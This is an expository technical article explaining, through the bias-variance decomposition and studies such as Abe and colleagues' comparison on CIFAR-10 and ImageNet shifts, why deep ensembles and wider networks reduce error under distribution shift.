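# Ensembles and network width as sources of robustness to distribution shift

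## Prediction error, averaging and network width

A machine-learning model's average prediction error on new inputs, called the loss, usually rises when those inputs differ systematically from the examples it was trained on. Two simple methods often reduce the loss. One is to widen the network by adding units to each layer, and the other is to train several networks separately and average their predictions. Neither method uses information about how the new data differ from the training data, so it is not obvious why either should help. Most explanations start from an old idea in statistics, that prediction error can be split into bias and variance.

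A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is tested or used on. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model that is trained on daytime images and then has to work at night. The model's in-distribution (ID) loss is its average error on new daytime images, and its out-of-distribution (OOD) loss is its average error on night images. In a covariate shift, the kinds of input or their frequencies change, but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. The shift from day to night is one example. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) gives another, in which a model trained on photographs of dogs has to classify drawings of dogs, for which the correct label is still "dog".

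In other shifts, a correlation that the model learned changes. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025) defines a spurious correlation as a non-causal correlation in the training data that changes in the test data. An input feature with such a correlation is a spurious feature. If nearly every cow in the training photos stands on grass, green ground predicts "cow" in training, but a model that relies on it can misclassify a cow on a beach. The animal's shape is a core feature, which predicts the label in both places.

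An ensemble is a group of K separately trained models whose predictions are averaged, such as five networks trained on the same photographs from different random initial weights. When the members are neural networks that differ only in their random seed (the number that fixes the initial weights and the other chance elements of training), the group is usually called a deep ensemble. The idea of ensembles long predates deep learning. In *Neural Network Ensembles*, Hansen and Salamon (1990) used cross-validation (testing on held-out examples) to choose a network's architecture and parameters, then showed that ensembles of similar networks could reduce the remaining error.

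The width D of a network is the number of units in a hidden layer. Much of the theory concerns random-feature models, which are networks with one hidden layer whose first-layer weights are random and fixed. The model computes D random functions of the input, and training adjusts only the output weights used to add them up. Training often includes a ridge penalty, which discourages large output weights. In a ridgeless model, which has no such penalty, training finds the smallest weights that fit the data. A model is overparameterised when it has enough parameters to fit every training example exactly, which for random-feature models means that D exceeds the number of training examples n.

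### Bias, variance and the error of an average

Take a single input with correct value y, and let f be a model's prediction for it. The prediction is partly a matter of chance, since another seed or another sample of training examples would have led to a different number. Write $\bar f$ for the average prediction over all these random choices. Adding and subtracting $\bar f$ inside the squared error gives

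$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f-y)^2\big] = (\bar f-y)^2 + \mathbb{E}\big[(f-\bar f)^2\big] = b^2 + v.$$

The cross term drops out because $f-\bar f$ averages to zero. The bias b is the error of the average prediction, and the variance v is the scatter of individual predictions around that average. Noisy labels add a third term that no model can reduce. *Neural Networks and the Bias/Variance Dilemma* (Geman, Bienenstock and Doursat, 1992) made this derivation familiar to neural network researchers.

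The bias-variance decomposition applies at each input separately, regardless of which distribution the input came from. The loss on a data set is the sum of bias and variance, averaged over the inputs in that set. A covariate shift changes which inputs enter the average but does not change the trained network.

Now let K models share the same bias b and variance v, and let r be the correlation between the deviations $f_i-\bar f$ of any two of them. The mean of their K predictions has the same bias as each member. Its variance is a sum of K variances and K(K−1) covariances, divided by K²:

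$$\frac{Kv + K(K-1)rv}{K^2} = v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

So the expected squared error of the ensemble is

$$b^2 + v\left(r+\frac{1-r}{K}\right).$$

With r = 0, averaging divides the variance by K. With r = 1, the members all err together and averaging does not reduce the error. For r between 0 and 1, the error falls towards b² + rv as K grows. Ueda and Nakano published a more general form in 1996 for members whose biases and variances may differ, and *DICE* (2021) restates it.

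Suppose the correct value is 10, and models of some type predict 11 on average with a standard deviation of 2. Then b² = 1 and v = 4, so a single model has an expected squared error of 5. Averaging four independent models reduces this to 1 + 4/4 = 2. The table compares this starting point with three shifts, each raising a single model's error to 17.

| Situation | b² | v | r | One model | Four models | Unlimited models |
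|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 1 | 4 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Higher variance | 1 | 16 | 0 | 17 | 5 | 1 |
| Higher bias | 13 | 4 | 0 | 17 | 14 | 13 |
| Correlated errors | 1 | 16 | 0.75 | 17 | 14 | 13 |

All three shifts raise a single model's error from 5 to 17. Using an ensemble of four brings the error back down to 5 after the shift that raises variance, but only to 14 after the other two. The last two rows have the same error, 13 + 4/K, at every ensemble size K, so plotting error against K cannot distinguish a biased family of models from one whose errors are correlated. The two problems have different remedies. More or different training data can reduce errors that come from an unlucky sample, but it may do nothing for a model that is wrong on average.

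Krogh and Vedelsby proved a second identity in *Neural Network Ensembles, Cross Validation, and Active Learning* (1995). The squared error of an ensemble equals the average squared error of its members minus their "ambiguity", the mean squared distance of the members' predictions from the ensemble's own. This follows from expanding each member's error around the ensemble prediction, since the cross terms cancel because the members' deviations from the mean sum to zero. The identity is an algebraic fact about a particular set of trained networks at a single input, so it also holds on shifted data. It also makes precise Krogh and Vedelsby's remark that a million identical networks hold no more information than one.

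In the worked example, the expected ambiguity of four members is 3 before the shift. It rises to 12 after the shift that raises variance but stays at 3 after each of the other two. In those two cases, the members agree as closely as before, although their error has more than tripled. Krogh and Vedelsby noted that strongly biased networks compute very similar functions and agree even on inputs outside the training set.

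These formulas apply to squared error and a plain average. In *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018) note that classification error does not split cleanly into bias and variance, but they prove that it is at most four times the corresponding squared error. For classifiers, then, bias and variance indicate roughly what averaging will do, but the table's exact arithmetic does not apply.

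### Variance from the seed and variance from the data

The correlation r has a concrete origin in a deep ensemble. All the members learn from one training set, and if that set happens to be misleading at some input, it misleads every member. Neal and colleagues separate this shared part from the rest with the law of total variance. Let S stand for the random training set and I for the random initialisation. Then

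$$\mathrm{Var}(f) = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_S\big[\mathrm{Var}_I(f\mid S)\big]}_{v_{\text{seed}}} + \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}_S\big(\mathbb{E}_I[f\mid S]\big)}_{v_{\text{data}}}.$$

To estimate the first term, one trains networks with many random seeds on the same data, measures the scatter of their predictions, and repeats this for several data sets. The second term is the scatter across training sets that would remain if one replaced each network with an infinite ensemble over seeds.

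Once the training set is fixed, networks with different seeds are independent of each other. Their deviations from $\bar f$ therefore have only the data part in common, which means that their covariance is $v_{\text{data}}$ and that r = $v_{\text{data}}$/v. Putting this into the ensemble formula gives

$$b^2 + v_{\text{data}} + \frac{v_{\text{seed}}}{K}.$$

Averaging over seeds removes only seed variance. In the last row of the table, a correlation of 0.75 means that 12 of the 16 units of variance come from the data, so adding more seeds cannot reduce the variance below 12.

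Training each member on different examples can be used to try to lower the correlation, but each member then learns from fewer examples. Krogh and Vedelsby tried this with five networks of 20 hidden units, trained to learn a square wave from 200 random examples. Holding out a different 40 examples from each network gave the same ensemble error as holding out none. They report that in other set-ups, holding out examples could either raise or lower the ensemble error.

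Differing definitions of variance cause some confusion here. Many theoretical papers hold the training set fixed and count only the randomness of the features as variance. *No Free Lunch From Random Feature Ensembles* (Ruben, Tong and colleagues, 2024) does this, and its ensemble error is bias² + variance/K. The "bias" in that formula includes the error caused by the particular training sample, which the wider definition counts as variance. This is also why the last two rows of the table coincide. With the data held fixed, the case of correlated errors has a squared bias of 13 and a variance of 4, on average over training sets.

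### Why a wide layer resembles an ensemble

Widening a network produces one model, with nothing outside it to average. The averaging happens inside the layer, and the random-feature model shows how. Let $\varphi_j(x)$ be the output of the j-th random unit for input x. The fitted prediction depends on these units only through the quantity

$$H(x,x') = \frac{1}{D}\sum_{j=1}^{D}\varphi_j(x)\,\varphi_j(x'),$$

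which statisticians call a kernel. It measures how alike two inputs are to the model, and so how strongly a training label at x′ pulls on the prediction at x. The kernel is an average over D independently drawn units. With ten units it depends heavily on which ten the seed happened to produce, whereas with 10,000 it comes out nearly the same for every seed. As D grows without limit the kernel settles on a fixed function. Every seed then gives the same predictions, and an ensemble of such models would be no better than any one of them. For large D the random part of the kernel has a variance proportional to 1/D, and one would expect the seed variance of the predictions to shrink at the same rate.

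An ensemble fits K models and then averages their predictions, whereas a wide layer averages over its units before fitting the data. The fit depends nonlinearly on the kernel, so the mean of many narrow fits need not equal one wide fit. Narrow models may also share a bias, which averaging does not remove. The gap can be small for overparameterised random-feature models. Ruben and colleagues find that, to leading order, their error depends on the number of models K and the number of features per model D only through the product KD, the total number of features.

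In ordinary networks, training also changes the first-layer weights, which makes the argument less tidy. Geiger, Jacot and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling description of generalization with number of parameters in deep learning*, argue that random initialisation causes fluctuations proportional to $N^{-1/4}$ in the output of a large network with N parameters. In a deep network N grows as the square of the width D, so the variance again falls as 1/D. They support this with scaling arguments and an experiment, but not a full proof. In the experiment, they trained fully connected networks with five hidden layers to tell odd digits from even ones, using 10,000 images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Once the networks were large enough to fit all the training data, the test error of a single network fell slowly as size increased. When they averaged 20 networks of each size,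 the error in that range was nearly flat.

This is good evidence that, on that task, width and averaging removed largely the same error. If width had mainly been reducing bias, the larger ensembles should have kept improving. A companion paper, *Disentangling feature and lazy training in deep neural networks* (2019), supports this reading. It found that ensemble performance levels off at the performance of a single infinitely wide network. Both experiments used test data like the training data.

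### The textbook expectation and the measurements

For a long time, the standard view was that wider networks should have more variance. A model with more parameters can fit the chance features of its training sample more closely, so bias should fall and variance should rise as the model grows, with the lowest test error at an intermediate size. Geman and colleagues wrote that "the price to pay for achieving low bias is high variance." Their experiments showed this tradeoff clearly for nearest-neighbour and kernel methods, which predict from nearby training examples.

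Geman and colleagues' results for networks on handwritten digits were less clear. They flipped each pixel of 1,200 small images with probability 0.2 to make the task harder, then trained networks with up to 24 hidden units on random subsets of 200 images. The variance dipped for the largest networks, which they attributed to convergence problems and perhaps to stopping training early. Neal (2019), in the master's thesis *On the Bias-Variance Tradeoff*, re-examined the published curves and observed that variance falls over roughly the last two thirds of the plotted range of widths, so the evidence for the tradeoff in networks was thin from the start.

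Neal and colleagues had by then measured bias and variance directly in fully connected networks with one hidden layer. For each width they trained 50 networks, each on a different resampled version of the training set to approximate drawing fresh data, and continued training long after the networks fitted every example. Both bias and variance fell as the networks widened, on MNIST and on two collections of colour images, CIFAR-10 (objects) and SVHN (house numbers). They fell even when MNIST was cut down to 100 training examples, where one would expect a huge network to behave worst. In a separate task, networks with widths from 5 to 10,000 learned a noisy sine curve from 80 points. The widest networks learned curves that lay much closer to one another than those of the narrow networks.

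To find the source of the decline, they trained another 100 networks per width, using ten seeds on each of ten resampled training sets. Variance from the seed fell with width once the networks were overparameterised, while variance from the training data rose slowly and then levelled off. The textbook intuition was partly right about variance from the training data, but it did not cover variance from the seed, which the classical analysis does not treat as random.

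On the 100-example task, the result depended on tuning the training algorithm's step size separately for each width. When Neal and colleagues used one fixed step size, variance followed a U-shaped curve instead. The result also did not extend to depth, as variance gradually increased when they added layers and kept the width constant.

Studies disagree somewhat about whether the training data or the initialisation contributes more variance. In the overparameterised networks of Neal and colleagues, most of the remaining variance came from the data. *Feature-Learning Networks Are Consistent Across Widths At Realistic Scales* (2023) cites other work in which initialisation is the dominant source when parameters outnumber examples and the labels contain little noise. The two findings need not conflict, because the ranking depends on width, the amount of data and label noise. A wide enough network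 has almost no seed variance left, and a large, clean training set leaves little data variance. The ranking determines how much an ensemble can gain, and it has to be measured separately for each kind of model and test data.

A linear model that Neal and colleagues analyse shows how a shift can alter it. The model has p input dimensions and n < p training examples with label noise of variance σ². Training starts from random weights of variance 1/p, and only the noise and the starting weights vary from run to run. Write $x_\perp$ for the part of a new input x that is perpendicular to all the training inputs, and $\Sigma^{+}$ for the pseudo-inverse of $X^\top X$, where the rows of X are the training inputs. The variance of the prediction at x is

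$$\frac{\lVert x_\perp\rVert^2}{p} + \sigma^2\,x^\top \Sigma^{+} x.$$

The first term is seed variance, which arises because training changes the weights only in directions spanned by the training inputs. In all other directions, the weights keep their random starting values. The second term is data variance, which is large when x points in a direction along which the training inputs barely varied. Averaged over the training inputs, the first term is zero and the second is at most σ², however many parameters the model has.

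A shifted input has no such guarantee. If it moves along a direction in which the training inputs varied little, data variance grows, and every seed shares that error. If it moves in a direction absent from training, seed variance grows, which an ensemble can average away, but bias grows too. In this model the squared bias is $(\theta^\top x_\perp)^2$, where θ denotes the true weights and $x_\perp$ is the part of the input that lies in the new direction. Averaging more seeds does not reduce this bias, because the training data contain no information about the part of θ in that direction.

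## Ensembles against larger single networks on new versions of CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

*Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (Abe, Buchanan and colleagues, 2022) tested whether ensembles protect against distribution shift in a way that no single network can match. They might, because an ensemble has more variance to average away when a shift makes networks with different seeds disagree more. The paper compared ensembles with single networks, including larger ones, on several sets of shifted images. The ensembles reduced the loss on those images, but only by about as much as one would expect from any network that improved equally on ordinary test images.

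The belief they tested grew out of *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016), which introduced deep ensembles. An older method trained each member on a different random resample of the training data. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell found that random initial weights were enough, and that resampling could make the results worse. Later comparisons by other researchers found that these ensembles tended to beat approximate Bayesian networks, which try to learn a distribution over weights in one training run, and that the advantage was largest on shifted data.

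In *Deep Ensembles*, Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan (2019) investigated why ensembles work well. They trained image classifiers from several random seeds, then sampled many sets of weights around each trained network. The sampled networks made much the same predictions as the original, even when their weights were far from the original's. Networks trained from different seeds had nearly orthogonal weights and made clearly different predictions.

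The difference between independent seeds and networks drawn from a single training run grew under shift. On CIFAR-10-C, a copy of the CIFAR-10 test set with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions at five strengths, the disagreement between seeds rose with the strength of the corruption. Fort and colleagues also tested their CIFAR-10 networks on SVHN, a set of house-number images that belong to none of the classes the networks had learned. On SVHN, the average divergence between members' predicted probabilities was 0.384 for independent seeds and at most 0.155 for any method that drew its members from a single training run.

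Fort and colleagues took this as the explanation for why ensembles do well under shift. Because the competing methods all used the same architecture, their experiments support only the narrower claim that retraining from a new seed gives more useful variety than perturbing an existing network. The experiments don't show whether one larger network would have done as well, and answering that requires a way to distinguish robustness from accuracy.

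### Robustness beyond what accuracy predicts

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, give an example in which classifier A gets 80% of ordinary test images right and 75% of shifted ones, while classifier B gets 90% and 76%. B's accuracy drops by 14 points, compared with 5 for A. Ranking the two by accuracy on shifted images would make B look more robust, although its one-point lead may come from being a better classifier in general.

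Taori and colleagues therefore started from a baseline. They took 78 standard models trained on ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes. They plotted each model's accuracy on the ordinary test set against its accuracy on ImageNetV2, a second test set that Recht and colleagues had collected earlier by following the original procedure. Every model did worse on the new images, but once the axes were rescaled, the points lay almost exactly on a straight line (r² = 1.00). Let β(a) be the OOD accuracy that this line predicts for a model with ID accuracy a. The model's effective robustness is

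$$\rho = a_{\text{OOD}} - \beta(a_{\text{ID}}).$$

A model on the line has ρ = 0, whatever its accuracy. Many of the 204 models in the full study were trained with methods meant to make them robust, but most of these had little or no effective robustness on natural shifts such as ImageNetV2. The main exception was models trained on far more data, but their gains were small and uneven. A network trained on 11,000 ImageNet classes had ρ = 2.1 percentage points, while one trained on 300 million images had ρ = −0.23.

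Taori and colleagues also define relative robustness, which is how much an intervention raises a model's OOD accuracy. An intervention can have high relative robustness but no effective robustness, which is the possibility that matters for ensembles.

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) extended these plots to more than 3,000 models and several more shifts. They rescaled both accuracies with the probit function Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution. A straight line then explained 99.5% of the variation on CIFAR-10.1, a re-collected CIFAR-10 test set, and 99.1% on CINIC-10, which has the same ten classes but takes its photographs from ImageNet. Nearest-neighbour classifiers and kernel machines fell on the same line as deep networks. Changing a network's size, training time or number of training images only moved it along the line. The line is therefore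 a natural baseline for comparing larger networks with ensembles.

Miller and colleagues offer a toy model in which the line follows from a short calculation. Let the label y be +1 or −1 with equal probability, and let the inputs be normally distributed around yμ, with standard deviation σ in each of p dimensions. A linear classifier with weight vector θ of length one is then right with probability Φ(θ·μ/σ). Now suppose that a shift multiplies μ by α, adds a step of length δ in a random direction Δ, and multiplies σ by γ. Substituting the new mean and standard deviation gives

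$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{OOD}}) = \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{ID}}) + \frac{\delta}{\gamma\sigma}\,\theta\cdot\Delta.$$

In high dimensions, a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any θ chosen without knowledge of it, so the last term is of order 1/√p. All linear classifiers therefore fall close to one line of slope α/γ, whatever procedure produced them. Summing the scores of several linear classifiers gives another linear classifier, so in this model an ensemble falls on the line too. Theory for random-feature regression also predicts such lines under some shifts and explains why ensembles would lie on them.

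Some shifts break the pattern. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images whose OOD test images come from a hospital absent from training, models with 95% ID accuracy had OOD accuracies from about 50% to 95%. When Miller and colleagues added plain Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images, the line explained only 44% of the variation. It explained 93% when they gave the noise the same covariance as the images, which agrees with the toy model. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that the correlation can turn negative when training data are noisy and the inputs contain many irrelevant or spurious features.

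### Ensembles on the single-network line

Abe and colleagues reused 137 CIFAR-10 networks, covering 32 architectures, from Miller and colleagues and the 78 standard ImageNet models from Taori and colleagues. To build ensembles, they used five copies of each of ten CIFAR-10 architectures and three ImageNet architectures. The copies differed only in their initial weights and the order of the training images. For each architecture, they left out one copy at a time to form five overlapping ensembles of K = 4 networks. They tested all the CIFAR-10 networks and ensembles on CIFAR-10.1 and CINIC-10, all the ImageNet ones on ImageNetV2, and both groups on corrupted versions of their original test sets.

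If diversity gave extra protection, the ensembles would have lower OOD error than single networks with the same ID error. Abe and colleagues checked this for the error rate and for two measures that use the predicted probabilities, the log loss and the Brier score, because many of the claimed benefits of ensembles were based on such measures. The log loss is minus the logarithm of the probability a model gives the correct class. The Brier score is the squared distance between the vector of predicted probabilities and a vector with a one for the correct class and zeros elsewhere.

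On all three measures, the ensembles fell among the single networks. The table lists R², the share of the variation in OOD performance that a straight line explains, for lines fitted to the single networks, to the ensembles, and to both together. If the ensembles followed a clearly separate line, the line fitted to both should fit noticeably worse.

| OOD test set | Measure | Single networks | Ensembles | One line for both |
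|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | Error rate | 0.994 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| ImageNetV2 | Log loss | 0.984 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| ImageNetV2 | Brier score | 0.985 | 0.991 | 0.989 |
| CINIC-10 | Error rate | 0.883 | 0.848 | 0.853 |
| CINIC-10 | Log loss | 0.864 | 0.896 | 0.894 |
| CINIC-10 | Brier score | 0.890 | 0.873 | 0.876 |

The common line fits about as well as the separate ones. The ImageNet rows are more convincing because they compare 93 single networks with 274 ensembles and the fit is very close. The CINIC-10 rows compare only 54 single networks with 380 ensembles. Abe and colleagues print the same figures for CIFAR-10.1 as for CINIC-10, so one of the two sets is almost certainly a copying error.

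They also report that the fitted coefficients for accuracy differ by at most 1%, meaning an absolute difference of 0.01. On CIFAR-10 the coefficients are 0.029 for single networks and 0.039 for ensembles, with standard errors of 0.006 and 0.002, so the gap is a third of the smaller value, though chance could plausibly have produced it. The coefficients also look like intercepts rather than slopes. If the value for single networks on ImageNet, 0.105, were a slope, a gain of ten points on ImageNet would bring only about one point on ImageNetV2, and the t-statistics in the same table do not match slopes with so close a fit. Two lines can share an intercept and still diverge, so the common fit and the overlap of the plotted points are better evidence than the 1% difference.

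Four copies of one architecture may not be diverse enough to show the benefit, so Abe and colleagues also sorted their models into bins by ID accuracy and averaged four randomly chosen models from the same bin, whatever their architectures. These mixed ensembles fell on the line too.

"Implicit" ensembles, which get several predictions out of one network, also fell on the single-network line. Monte Carlo dropout switches off random units at test time, and MIMO trains several subnetworks inside a larger one. The evidence for these methods is thinner, since it comes from six models for CIFAR-10 and twelve for ImageNet. Abe and colleagues include BatchEnsemble, whose members share most of their weights, in the same conclusion. But *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026) concludes that it behaves more like a single model than a true ensemble. If so, its place on the single-network line reveals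 little about diversity.

Under strong image corruptions, the single networks' results did not follow a linear trend. The ensembles' results scattered over the same range, so their lack of an advantage does not seem to depend on the shift producing such a trend. Abe and colleagues found one exception on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles had some effective robustness in expected calibration error, which measures how far a model's confidence departs from its accuracy. This exception did not appear on the other test sets, and it concerns confidence more than prediction loss.

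### How disagreement lowers the Brier score

The result can look paradoxical. Fort and colleagues found that members disagree more under shift, and disagreement is what an ensemble profits from. For the Brier score, one can write down the profit exactly. Let $f_k$ be the vector of class probabilities from member k, $f_{\text{ens}}$ the average of these vectors, and $e_y$ the vector with a one for the correct class. Applying Krogh and Vedelsby's ambiguity identity to each class probability and adding up the results gives

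$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f_k-e_y\rVert^2-\lVert f_{\text{ens}}-e_y\rVert^2=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\lVert f_k-f_{\text{ens}}\rVert^2.$$

The left side is the average member's Brier score minus the ensemble's, and the right side is the variance among the members, summed over classes. Equation 6 in the main text of Abe and colleagues reverses the two terms on the left, which would make every ensemble worse than its average member. The derivation in their appendix ends with the correct sign.

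Suppose two members of an ensemble assign probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 to the correct one of two classes. Their Brier scores are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. The ensemble's probability is 0.7 and its score is 0.18, which is 0.08 better than that average. If the other class had been correct, the members would have scored 1.62 and 0.50 and the ensemble 0.98, again 0.08 better than the average. The gain depends only on how far apart the members' predictions are, not on which class is correct. The ensemble's log loss also never exceeds its members' average, but the size of that gap depends on the correct class. The ensemble's accuracy, however, can be lower than its members' average.

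So Fort and colleagues' observation implies that averaging improves the Brier score more on corrupted images than on clean ones, but it does not imply effective robustness. A better single network can also gain more on images where there is more error to remove, and the baseline already accounts for this. Ensembling would provide effective robustness only if it gained more under shift than a single network with the same ID improvement.

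Abe and colleagues also examined why the disagreement grows. For every image, they compared the variance among five members with the members' average uncertainty, measured as one minus the sum of the squared class probabilities. The members disagreed more on CINIC-10 than on CIFAR-10, but they disagreed about equally on images from the two sets when they were individually equally unsure. The same held for ImageNet and ImageNetV2, and in most other comparisons the difference was a few per cent or less. Occasional exceptions occurred under synthetic corruption, such as the DenseNet-169 architecture on the strongest Gaussian noise.

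By the Brier identity, this means that averaging usually gives the same gain on a shifted image as on an ordinary image for which the members' predictions are equally uncertain. The shifted sets just contain more images with uncertain predictions. This makes it less surprising that ID performance predicts an ensemble's OOD performance so well.

### Four ResNet-18s against one wide network

Two methods can lie on the same line and still correct different mistakes. To compare them image by image, Abe and colleagues used an ensemble of four ResNet-18s, which are 18-layer convolutional networks, and a single WideResNet-18-4, a related design with wider layers. The two had the same Brier scores, 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on the newer CIFAR-10.1, and nearly the same accuracy. The ensemble's accuracy was 94.26% on CIFAR-10 and 86.10% on CIFAR-10.1, compared with 94.28% and 86.26% for the wide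 network.

For each image, they computed how much the ensemble and the wide network each improved on the Brier score of a single ResNet-18. The two sets of improvements had a correlation of 0.81 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-10.1. An ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older and plainer design, also had nearly the same Brier scores as the same wide network, about 0.093 on CIFAR-10 and 0.48 on CINIC-10.

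The raw correlations are inflated because both gains are measured from the same baseline, the single ResNet-18. Both alternatives have room to improve on images that the ResNet-18 gets badly wrong, but not on images that it gets right. Even if the three models' per-image scores were unrelated and equally variable, the two gains would have a correlation of 0.5, because the ResNet-18's score enters both.

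Abe and colleagues address much of this problem with controls. They replaced the ensemble with another single network of similar performance, or the wide network with another ensemble, and recomputed the gains. In a statistical test, none of the controls differed significantly from the original pattern. The test therefore gave no evidence that an ensemble and a wide network have less in common than two single networks or two ensembles do.

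The correlation between these gains is consistent with width and averaging removing the same variance, but does not establish it. Some images are borderline, and almost any improvement will tip them towards the correct class. A wide network with less bias could therefore correct the same images as an ensemble with less variance, and the gains would correlate just as well. A more direct test would be to train the wide network from many seeds, measure its remaining seed variance on the shifted images, and see whether averaging several wide networks still helps. Geiger and colleagues' digit experiment came close to this, but used only ordinary test data.

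Abe and colleagues also matched their ensembles and single networks on performance but not on compute. Their result implies that when a single network performs as well as an ensemble, there is no reason to expect the ensemble to be more robust on these shifts. It doesn't show which of the two takes less compute to reach that performance.

### Later evidence

An ensemble still improves on one of its own members under shift. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* tested ResNet-18s trained on CIFAR-10. A single network's accuracy fell from 94.1% on ordinary images to 55.8% on the most strongly corrupted ones, and its log loss rose from 0.237 to 2.545. A deep ensemble was more accurate than the single network on both sets of images. This result shows relative robustness, but it does not test effective robustness because the ensemble was not compared with a better single network.

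A single network that matches an ensemble may not always be available. Abe and colleagues note that training one is not always straightforward, and later work on language models describes a case in which it may be impossible. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) extrapolates the loss of a single model to 3.43 as its number of parameters grows without limit. For an ensemble of models with 300 million parameters each, the extrapolated loss falls to 3.34 as the number of members grows. The suggested reason is that a single network tends to learn only one of several features that would each predict the answer, while separate training runs pick up different ones.

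*Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026), however, compares ensembles with a single larger model at equal total parameters or equal training compute, and finds that most of the ensembles have higher loss. This is compatible with the earlier result, which concerns extrapolated limits rather than fixed budgets. Neither comparison measures robustness to shift, but both are relevant because Abe and colleagues' advice depends on having a single network that performs as well as the ensemble.

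Zhang and Bottou's 2023 work more directly challenges Abe and colleagues, who looked for an advantage of this kind and did not find it. According to *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026), Zhang and Bottou found that an ensemble of small networks beat one larger network by a substantial margin on OOD data, although the two performed similarly on ID data. Yang and colleagues reached the same conclusion in 2025 after matching the number of training steps. The same review places a 2026 study by Mandal and colleagues on the other side, because better optimisation of the individual members helped more than enlarging the ensemble.

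The choice of shift could explain the conflict. On ImageNetV2, almost all models, including most of those trained with methods designed for robustness, stay on the linear trend between accuracy on the original and new test sets, so ensembles were likely to stay on it too. The multiple-feature explanation suggests that results may differ when a shift makes one feature useless and another decisive. A large network that never learned the decisive feature will then fail, while a few members of an ensemble may have learned it. CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2 are poor tests for this effect because they imitate the original collection procedure.

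These comparisons all assume that the members differ from each other. However, *Asymmetric Duos* (2025) notes that practitioners now commonly fine-tune a large pretrained model, and that members fine-tuned from the same starting point tend to be too similar for averaging to help much. Deep ensembles are therefore often limited to moderate-sized models trained from scratch, like those of Abe and colleagues.

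Training from scratch does not guarantee diversity either, as Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy found in *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?* (2026). A graph neural network makes predictions about linked data, such as roads or molecules, by repeatedly combining information from neighbouring nodes. On most of their datasets, an ensemble of five assigned under 1% more likelihood to the correct answers than a single network did for classification, and typically about 5% more for regression. Ensembles on standard image benchmarks gain around 20%.

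To create a shift, Vieira and colleagues trained on nodes whose neighbours have few links to one another and tested on nodes in tightly knit neighbourhoods. On Artnetviews, a regression task, the share of label variance that the ensemble explained fell from 60% to 36%. On Tolokers2, a classification task, its average precision fell from 0.617 to 0.474. Yet the ensemble's members shared most of their errors, and its likelihood gain over a single network stayed below 3% on Artnetviews and below 1% on Tolokers2.

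The members' weights were not the same. When Vieira and colleagues averaged the weights of several members into one network, it generally did worse than a single member, which suggests that different weights had produced nearly the same function. They trace the agreement to the way these networks smooth predictions across links. Define the energy of a set of predictions as the sum, over all links, of the squared difference between the two linked nodes. Suppose that every member fits the training labels exactly and that the members' average energy is at most $E_{\max}$. The mean prediction also fits the labels, so its energy is at least $E_{\min}$, the lowest energy that any such fit can have. This leaves at most $E_{\max}-E_{\min}$ for the members' deviations from the mean. The deviations are zero at the training nodes and can grow only gradually away from them, so their total variance obeys

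$$V \le \frac{E_{\max}-E_{\min}}{\lambda},$$

where the constant λ depends on the graph and is small when some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes. Strong smoothing keeps $E_{\max}$ low and so leaves little room for disagreement, even where the shared prediction is wrong. The bound fits one further observation. The regression dataset with the largest ensemble gain, about 14% though with a wide margin of error, was Chameleon, in which linked nodes often have different labels and a good model cannot smooth so much.

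The study by Vieira and colleagues gives a clear case in which OOD error rises while disagreement between ensemble members stays low, so averaging can remove little of the error. It did not compare ensembles with larger single networks, so it does not replicate the test on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The best single seed sometimes performed nearly as well as the whole ensemble, and they suggest that choosing that seed on validation data might keep most of the benefit while running only one network.

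## Random-feature regression when the input covariance changes

In Abe and colleagues' experiments, ensembles and single networks fell on the same line relating ID to OOD performance, but the experiments do not show why the line exists or why larger networks sit further along it. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) answers both questions for random-feature models by deriving exact formulas for the error. In these models, widening the network lowers both ID and OOD error by shrinking a single variance term. The OOD error also contains a part that remains at any width, and under a severe shift this part can be most of the error.

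### Two covariance matrices and a linear target

The inputs are vectors of p numbers from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero. Their covariance matrix, which describes how much they vary in each direction, is S for the training inputs and S* for the test inputs. There are always p perpendicular directions along which the training inputs vary independently. Let $\lambda_i$ be the variance of the training inputs along the i-th of these directions, and $r_i$ the variance of the test inputs along the same direction. Without a shift, $r_i = \lambda_i$ for every i. The results depend on the shift only through the pairs $(\lambda_i, r_i)$.

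The label of an input x is $\theta^\top x/\sqrt{p}$ plus noise of variance σ². The true weights θ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so on average every direction matters equally to the label. The labels follow the same rule at test time and only the input distribution changes, which makes this a covariate shift. Each of the D random units applies a fixed nonlinear activation function to a randomly weighted sum of the inputs. One such function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. The test error compares predictions with the noise-free label, and the bias and variance are defined by averaging over the random features, the training inputs and the label noise.

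Tripuraneni and colleagues let n, p and D grow to infinity with their ratios fixed. The error then converges to a limit that can be computed from the ratios and the pairs $(\lambda_i, r_i)$. Simulations with p = 512 agreed well with these predictions.

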